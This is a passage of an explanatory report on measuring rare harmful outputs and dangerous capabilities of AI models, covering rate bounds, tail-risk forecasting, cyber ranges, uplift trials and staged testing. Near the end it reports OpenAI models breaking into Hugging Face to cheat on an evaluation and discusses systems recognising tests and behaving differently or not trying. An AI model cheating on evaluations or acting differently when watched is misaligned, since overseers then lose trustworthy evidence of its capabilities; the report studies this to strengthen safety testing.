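A clean result, meaning no harmful answers, can be quite strong evidence of a lower harm rate when the rates being compared are relatively high. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After a clean result on 520 prompts, the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Even a single harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher one only to about 44%.

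Kaur describes this as a boundary between common and rare harms, but an evaluator usually doesn't know beforehand how common a harm is. The formula should use the lowest rate that would be unacceptable, which might be 1% for mildly bad advice and 0.001% for serious help with a weapon. Ruling out a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 prompts.

Evaluators can avoid such numbers with a procedure that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. For example, a team of expert attackers might get a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team would then fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so one failed campaign would cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, and two would cut them by a factor of 81. With a fixed set of prompts and candidate harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, an evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without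 a harmful answer to cut the odds by a factor of nine.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and the real ones are hard to measure. To learn how often the team succeeds against unsafe models, the evaluator must test the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The team's success rate against safe models matters just as much. If the team succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, each failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5.

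A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the previous reply. A second trial requires starting from scratch, preferably with a different expert.

### When the runs are not independent

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ can make a clean result look much stronger than it is if the runs resemble one another. Suppose a suite of 520 prompts contains only 52 different requests, each in ten wordings. If a model always treats the ten wordings alike, the evaluator has only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

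Most cases lie between these extremes. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones and the rule of three gives a bound of about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group and gives a bound of about 0.8% in this example.

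An evaluator who has seen no events can't estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The evaluator has to assume a value or take one from a similar test in which some events occurred.

Different wordings of the same request can differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, they estimated the probability at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore poor evidence about the others, even when people would consider them equivalent.

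Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent trials either. In the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur discusses, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported a problem on 4 of the prompts. On one of those four, about half of the answers had the problem. Readers can calculate the share of prompts with a problem, but not the share of answers, which is closer to what users experience.

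All the runs may also fail for the same reason. If an incorrect network setting makes an attack impossible, the system will fail no matter how many times the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator can check for this by having a human expert, or a system that has solved the task before, attempt it in exactly the same environment.

### How an average hides concentrated danger

Two systems with the same average rate of harmful answers may pose very different dangers, like the earlier pair of systems with a 30% success rate. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100 half the time and never to the other 99. Its average rate is 0.5%, the same as that of a system that answers each of the 100 prompts harmfully 0.5% of the time.

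| | Concentrated: one prompt at 50%, 99 at zero | Even: 100 prompts at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that one run of each prompt shows nothing | 50% | 61% |
| Chance of success in ten tries at the worst prompt | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| Chance of success in ten tries at a random prompt | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A test with one run per prompt can hardly distinguish the two systems. An attacker who knows the worst prompt and tries it ten times will almost certainly succeed against the concentrated system but would usually fail against the even one.

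The concentrated system looks safer on the average pass@10 over all the prompts, shown in the last row. It is safer against someone who picks a prompt at random and sticks to it, but attackers can search for prompts that work and share them. Kim and colleagues show algebraically that a model can have a higher average success rate than another and still be less likely to succeed within a given number of tries. An evaluator should therefore report the highest rates for individual prompts as well as the average.

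To find those rates, the evaluator needs both many prompts and repeated runs. A set of 20 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of the one-in-100 kind, and repeating the same 20 won't help. With a thousand prompts and one run each, the evaluator will probably see a few harmful answers but won't know whether those prompts produce them half the time or almost never. A reasonable approach is to run many prompts once or twice and then repeat the ones that produced anything suspicious.

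Angell and colleagues found that individual prompts often have a low but nonzero rate of harmful answers. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' refusals. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, Llama answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests answered harmfully at least once rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

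Another model judged whether the answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes can affect the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's share was much lower with the same judge, which suggests that false alarms don't explain most of Llama's result. But when measuring rates this low, people should check the flagged answers.

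### Estimating a rate too low to observe

Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so researchers have adapted methods that engineers use to estimate rare failures.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from a more harmful version of the model and then corrects the estimate for the change. They make this version by pushing the model's internal activity in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 10% from the altered model and 0.01% from the original. The altered model gives it 1,000 times as often, so the evaluator counts each appearance as a thousandth of an event. If it appears in 50 of 500 answers, the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. Ordinary sampling of 500 answers would miss it about 95% of the time.

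If the altered model differs too much from the original, it may produce harmful answers that the original would almost never give and miss the ones the original would give. Angell and colleagues therefore adjusted how strongly they altered the model and had it write only the first part of each answer, with the original writing the rest. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single replies from small models without step-by-step reasoning.

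*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour without that access. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The evaluator generates random prompts, scores how severe each response is, and keeps the prompts that produced the most severe responses. The evaluator then makes small changes to those prompts, accepts only changes that produce responses at least as severe, and repeats the process. If the evaluator keeps the top tenth three times and 30% of the final set reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

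Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries. The behaviours tested were extremely long and, for the open models, repetitive answers, which are costly but not dangerous under most threat models. The method requires a graded score, so it wouldn't work for an attack that either succeeds or fails unless the evaluator could measure partial progress. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

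### Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

No feasible test is as large as the deployment of a popular model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of OpenAI's models, analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If a test of that size on one model found no events, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 2.3 events per million conversations. At a billion conversations a day, that would be up to about 2,300 events daily.

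*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such events from a much smaller test. It starts with each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that one response to the query shows the behaviour in question. (This is narrower than the use of "elicitation" to mean drawing out a system's best performance.) A query may produce no harmful answer when the evaluator tries it once but still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore learn about risk from these probabilities even when no harmful answer has appeared.

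The forecast uses only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because they account for most of the danger. From a test of 1,000 queries, the evaluator takes the ten highest values and turns each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Roughly one query in 1,000 scores as high as the highest of these, and roughly one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. The evaluator plots the logarithm of these fractions against the scores, fits a straight line and extends it to one query in 100,000, or however many the deployment will have. The score at that point on the line, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst query.

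Suppose, as a made-up example, that the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and because the line is straight on this scale, it shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 0.003%, for the worst query in 10,000, and about 0.04% for the worst in 100,000.

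The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the plotted line is approximately straight at high scores. They support this partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the assumption is a plausible guess rather than a derived result.

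Evaluators can use the same line to forecast the total risk over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a 0.001% chance of eliciting a harmful answer, no single query would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. They used results from small sets of queries to predict the worst query in much larger sets. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were.

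The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than these percentages suggest. If the average and the percentages cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

The forecasting method usually errs on the side of caution, but its forecasts for the worst query were still too low 34% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

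Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In some cases, no query in the small set had an elicitation probability above 50%, but at least one query in the large set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

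All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the large sets differed from the small ones only in size. The method can't account for attackers who change their approach after seeing how the model responds. Jones and colleagues also didn't test it on deployments of billions of queries.

### Later tests of the forecast

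Two studies from 2026 test the method further and reach different results. In the more worrying one, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for a set only about eight times as large (2,050 prompts), and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

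They trace such failures to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test set includes every kind of query that matters. Suppose a particular style of attack makes up one query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten examples. If that style is much more effective than the others, the line will describe only the ordinary queries, and no statistical method can recover the missing information from them.

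This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so even a small sample was likely to include the main kinds of query. Real prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum also explain that forecasts in the original experiments were more often too high because the highest scores in a small test are usually rarer than the method assumes, which makes the line climb too quickly. When the line is otherwise a good description, the forecast is only slightly too high. The direction of the error also depends on what the evaluator measures. On the same collection of conversations, the forecast for a general toxicity score was too high on average.

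Angell and colleagues report a better result. They estimated the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one specific sentence, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the original experiments. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%. But this was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same requests in both.

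Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. The method might help a developer who can retrain the model, but training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer. The developer would have to check the new model with measurements that were not used in training.

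For now, a forecast is more useful for warning of a danger than for ruling one out. If the forecast probability of harm is high at the scale of the planned deployment, the developer has good reason to investigate before release, even though the test showed no harm. A low forecast is much weaker evidence of safety, because it depends on the test set including the most effective kinds of attack.

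## Building scenarios that resemble the feared harm

An evaluator can measure a system's success rate to within a percentage point and still misjudge the danger if the task leaves out what makes the harm difficult in practice. A scenario includes those difficulties in the test. The added detail makes the result easier to interpret, but the result then applies only to the people and conditions in the scenario.

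### The parts of a scenario

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform. The threat model, bottleneck and threshold all follow from that decision. In the paper's running example, an official must decide whether to allow a system to be deployed when it might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and the local jurisdiction, so if there is no nuclear plant nearby, the evaluator doesn't need a scenario about one.

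A full scenario has eight parts. The table gives a made-up example of a cyberattack.

| Part | Example | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An outside criminal working alone | An employee already has a way into the network |
| Goal | Copying a company's customer database | Disabling the company's computers may take different skills |
| Starting skill | Can program but has no security training | An expert needs less help and notices more of the system's mistakes |
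| Resources | Two months and $2,000 | A richer attacker can pay for more attempts |
| System access | A public AI agent with its safeguards on | Someone running an open model can remove the safeguards |
| Obstacles | Outer defences, internal barriers and standard monitoring | Without monitoring, even a careless attack may succeed |
| Success criterion | The data leaves the network before the defenders react | A plan that experts rate highly is much weaker evidence |
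| Comparison without the AI | Similar people with a search engine and existing tools | A poorly equipped comparison group makes the AI look more useful |

Changing only the actor in a scenario can change whether the system is judged dangerous. Suppose the system gets through the outer defences in 4% of runs and, once inside, copies the database unnoticed in 50%. An outside criminal using it succeeds in 2% of attempts (0.04 × 0.5), far below a danger threshold of 20%, while an employee who starts inside the network succeeds in 50%, well above it. When the official in Gekker and colleagues' example worries only about insiders, researching the target from outside is no longer a critical capability, so the evaluator instead tests whether the system can help someone move between machines undetected.

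The actor's skill and organisation matter as much as their position. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, predicts that lone actors will gain information and troubleshooting help but remain limited by their expertise and by the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and act on the same information. States may gain the least in relative terms because they are already capable, though even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. The review therefore recommends reporting results separately for each user group and level of expertise.

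Evaluators have to define starting skill precisely enough to know whom to recruit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum level of expertise for each type of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and a minimum for every type except nuclear. For chemical weapons, participants must have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but not a degree. The chemical-weapons results therefore don't apply to trained chemists or to people who have never studied the subject.

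Some requirements of a scenario conflict. Gekker and colleagues discuss a test of whether a system can discover a flaw in software. A system with internet access may look up a published description of the flaw, but if the evaluator removes that access, the test becomes less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

The comparison without the AI is easy to get wrong. A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative gain. Ten releases that each raised attackers' success rate by a fifth would together multiply it by about six, even if no single release looked alarming. OpenAI's framework avoids this by comparing with the tools available in 2021. But with a fixed baseline, the measured gain also includes help that people could already get from models anyone can download.

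### AISI's simulated company network

A simulated environment tests what a system can do by itself. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers, divided into four separate sections called subnets. The system starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones.

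In an earlier talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute was moving beyond capture-the-flag challenges. In most of these, every machine can reach every other, and the only goal is to find hidden text. A real company's network has internal barriers, dead ends and several operating systems, and a document on one machine may reveal something useful about another. Software can assemble practice networks from stock parts, but Ghanem argues that this kind of coherent story is hard to generate automatically.

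AISI reports how many steps a system completes as well as whether it finishes. The steps vary in difficulty, so a system that completes 20 isn't necessarily twice as skilled as one that completes ten. They also come in sequence, so one hard step can prevent a system from being tested on the later ones. On Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. An evaluator could start extra runs beyond the obstacle, but those runs wouldn't test the whole attack.

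Even a clear stopping point can be hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that step counts alone don't show whether a system lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the lost plan but not the missing skill.

AISI's estimate of 20 hours for a human expert measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. A criminal may find 20 hours of work on an unguarded network easier than two hours on one where any mistake raises an alarm.

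The Last Ones is unguarded in this sense, with no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. These omissions could matter a great deal. If each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of triggering an alert that ended the attack, a system that never otherwise failed would finish only 38% of its runs. With a 10% chance per step, it would finish about 3%.

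Nobody can simply apply such a correction to AISI's results, because alerts had no consequences on this range. A system that triggered many alerts might be more careful if they did. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has network access, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones is uncertain.

Ghanem said in February 2025 that avoiding detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI's ranges still lacked active defenders when AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026, though it plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. According to Ghanem, realistic networks are hard to build partly because the people with the skills to do it are busy defending real ones. Using human defenders would also make the results vary with the defenders' skill.

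### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial tests what people can do with a system's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, in which access to AI made no significant difference. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

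The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitute materials. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

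The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

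Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members succeeded at growing cells 68.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress, even though few finished.

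After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The estimate is more precise because it uses more of the data, but it describes a single task, not the whole sequence. For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

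### What the trial could not detect

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high, and the trial had only nine successes, too few to estimate the ratio between the groups' success rates precisely.

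The power of a trial is the probability that it produces a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. The researchers calculated that if AI access had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if the odds had tripled, the chance would have been 73%.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed per group, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI:

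n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. With rates of 6.6% and 13.2%, n is about 320 people per group, or 640 in total. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. That test would need about 250 people per group, and their groups were less than a third of that size.

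The scenario also left out parts of the real task. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. People with more practice or newer models might benefit more from AI.

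*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on written and computer-based biology tasks, with many of the same models as the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had only 57 participants, and a few found some of the questions online, but the whole interval is well above 1. A large gain in answering questions evidently doesn't guarantee a similar gain in laboratory work.

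Gupta and colleagues, whose participants wrote attack plans, found a similar gap between good advice and measured uplift. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. They also measured how much people improved an existing plan when given AI access on a second day. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of that improvement could have come from the extra time.

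### Planning trials around false negatives

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. Researchers normally take most care to avoid reporting an effect that isn't real, but in a danger test, missing a real effect may be much worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the smallest increase that would be a safety concern and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it.

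The choice of that smallest increase matters more than the required power. Starting from the 6.6% success rate in Hong and colleagues' internet group, the approximate numbers are:

| Aim of the trial | Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fivefold increase | 5%, two-sided | 95% | 55 |
| Detect a doubling | 5%, two-sided | 80% | 320 |
| Detect a doubling | 5%, two-sided | 95% | 530 |
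| Detect a doubling | 0.5%, two-sided | 80% | 540 |
| Show that any increase is less than a doubling, if AI has no effect | 5%, one-sided | 80% | 380 |

The laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use. But it was much too small to reliably detect a doubling, which would also be serious if many people were attempting the harm.

The last row of the table is a form of equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend when a trial finds no significant difference. In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the effect is large enough to matter and look for evidence that it is smaller, whereas in an ordinary test they assume no effect and look for evidence of one. A full equivalence test has both an upper and a lower limit, but only the upper limit matters for assessing danger.

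Such a test of the core sequence in the laboratory trial would reject a fivefold increase but not a doubling, because the confidence interval extends to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably didn't raise novices' success rate fivefold under these conditions, but readers can easily misread "no significant difference" as evidence that the models made no difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. They treat an infinite ratio, where nobody could do the task unaided, as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny. This makes sense for true success rates but is risky with small samples. If one person out of 20 succeeds with AI and none out of 20 without it, the observed ratio is infinite. But even if AI made no difference, a single success would occur in the AI group half the time. A ratio can also exaggerate a small change. An increase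 from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but means only four more successes per thousand people. Trials should also report the difference in percentage points.

Other proposed standards conflict with this approach. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, including a significance level of 0.5% for claims of a new effect. This reduces false alarms, but with 320 people per group it would also lower the chance of detecting a doubling, from 80% to about 50%. The stricter level is better suited to scientific claims that others will build on than to decisions about safeguards, where a missed danger may do more harm than a few unnecessary precautions.

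*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, arguing that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer and that a rich description of how people use AI is more informative. Description is the better aim for a pilot study, which is too small for anything else. But several developers have published thresholds that trigger safeguards, and someone must decide whether a model has crossed them. A trial meant to support that decision needs a numerical standard that the researchers set in advance.

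### A cyber trial that newer agents overtook

RAND ran a similarly sized trial of cyberattacks for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave half of its 157 participants access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates of AI's effect on completion were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

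Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, a harness that lets a model run commands by itself, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity and intervened only when a process stopped responding. The follow-up describes capabilities as of April 2026. RAND published the original trial in May, so any reassurance it offered that difficult attacks were still beyond novices was out of date before most people could read it.

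The follow-up had no randomly assigned participants, so it doesn't measure how many novices would succeed. But it shows that someone able to install the software could have the system do most of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone as well as people with and without it, and this comparison shows why. Running the AI alone is also the cheapest part to repeat when a new model appears. In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

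The approach is less useful for laboratory work, where a person still has to handle the cells. It also requires the evaluator to restore the network before each run, because otherwise models tested later may look more capable than they are. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the target system.

### The test as a situation of its own

People behave differently in a trial than they would when planning a crime. Hong and colleagues' participants received hourly pay, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might work at night for a year and consult a friend, but would also have to obtain materials without attracting attention. These differences push the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

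Motivation is another difference. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack, and they think the AI gave participants a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. The motivational part of that uplift might not carry over to a committed criminal, who is already motivated, but it might be the most important part for a bored teenager.

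AI systems may also respond to the test itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a sophisticated system might recognise an evaluation and behave differently than it would in use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. They would not have that motive in ordinary use, though they might have other reasons to break into a company.

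When a system recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on whether the test measures propensity or capability. In a test of propensity, the system may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse, for example by attacking a network because it can tell that the network is artificial. A harmful action in an obviously artificial setting is therefore weaker evidence about real use than the same action in a convincing one. In a test of capability, a success still shows that the system can do the task, but a failure is less informative because the system may not have been trying.

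A system's ability to recognize a test is less of a problem when the danger comes from human misuse. If an evaluator has tried at least as hard as an attacker would to bring out a dangerous ability and failed, the attacker is unlikely to gain much from it either. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can in principle assess this kind of risk. They are much more pessimistic about systems that might pursue harmful aims of their own, because such a system could use abilities that no evaluator brought out.

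Evaluators can read the logs for signs that the system recognised the scenario as a test, and report how often this happened. They can also run a plainly artificial version and a realistic version of the same task. If the system behaves differently in the two, the realistic version is the better guide. If it behaves the same way, recognising a test may have no effect on its behaviour, or it may have recognised both as tests. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a finding of good behaviour on scenarios alone.

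### Cost, coverage and comparison

Realistic scenarios take a lot of time and money. Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 sessions on average and together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial with 640 people would take about 95,000 hours. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from each new model, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This could save a lot of money, but researchers would need many completed trials to fit the prediction. Old predictions could also fail after a shift like the one from chatbots to agents in RAND's challenges.

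Simulated networks take a long time to build, but AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing is therefore limited by the number of different networks rather than the number of runs. Because AISI has only a few simulated networks, it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of narrow tasks.

Testing only a few scenarios is a much bigger problem for ruling out danger than for finding it, because an AI system that fails to cause harm in those scenarios might still succeed in any that the evaluator didn't build. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system trained on unusual data might find a route to harm that no human expert would consider.

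No method removes this limit, but evaluators can make it visible by publishing a set of scenarios together with its coverage. Here is a simple version for someone who relies only on RAND's trial and AISI's range The Last Ones:

| Actor | Network without active defenders | Network with active defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a 2025 chatbot | Tested by Aguirre and colleagues | Not covered |
| Technical user with a 2025 chatbot | Tested by Aguirre and colleagues | Not covered |
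| AI system working alone, with access to the network | Tested by AISI | Not covered |
| Employee using an AI agent | Not covered | Not covered |

A decision-maker can see at once that these two tests can't support a claim about well-defended companies. But the table includes only the actors and conditions somebody thought to list, so evaluators should leave time for unscripted testing. Ghanem describes experts playing an unsophisticated attacker and following up whatever looks worrying, which can lead to a new row in the table.

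Results from different scenarios are also hard to compare. The laboratory trial measured completed work, Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, and Gupta and colleagues measured experts' ratings of plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such results directly. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Researchers could then compare trials with different overall tasks on the stages they share.

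Shared tasks would help more. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials, describes standard task libraries as one emerging solution. But developers may tune their systems to a well-known task, or its solution may leak. A sensible compromise is to keep a few shared tasks for comparison, replace them regularly, and design the other scenarios around the particular decision.

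Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to check that harmless substitute tasks predict performance on related tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. In their example, a substitute passes if its results explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. This is a low bar, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. A substitute that only just passed would help researchers decide what to investigate further but would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

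## Ordering the tests in stages

Few evaluators could afford a 640-person trial or a new simulated network for every model, so staged evaluation starts with a cheap test. But a dangerous system that passes the cheap test never gets the later tests that might have caught it.

### The five stages

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members were ordering their tests in April 2025. They start by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of models they have already assessed. If that doesn't settle the matter, they test for the bottleneck skills that experts think an attacker still lacks. The last resort is a threat simulation, which runs a large part of the attack from start to finish. With a verdict and a retest added, the procedure looks like this:

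| Stage | Purpose | What sends a system onward | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | Clear systems that are plainly no more capable than ones already judged safe | Scores close to a level of concern, or a new kind of ability | General benchmarks miss a specialised skill |
| Fuller automated tests | Look for each bottleneck skill, using strong elicitation | The system gets past every known bottleneck on some path to harm | Experts chose the wrong bottleneck |
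| Expert or scenario-based tests | Measure how far the system helps with the whole attack | All results go to the people who decide | The trial is too small or the scenario too narrow |
| Verdict | Choose the safeguards and decide on release | A later change that could void the verdict | Decision-makers treat weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety |
| Retest | Check whether the verdict still holds | A worrying result returns the system to the fuller tests | The retest comes too late |

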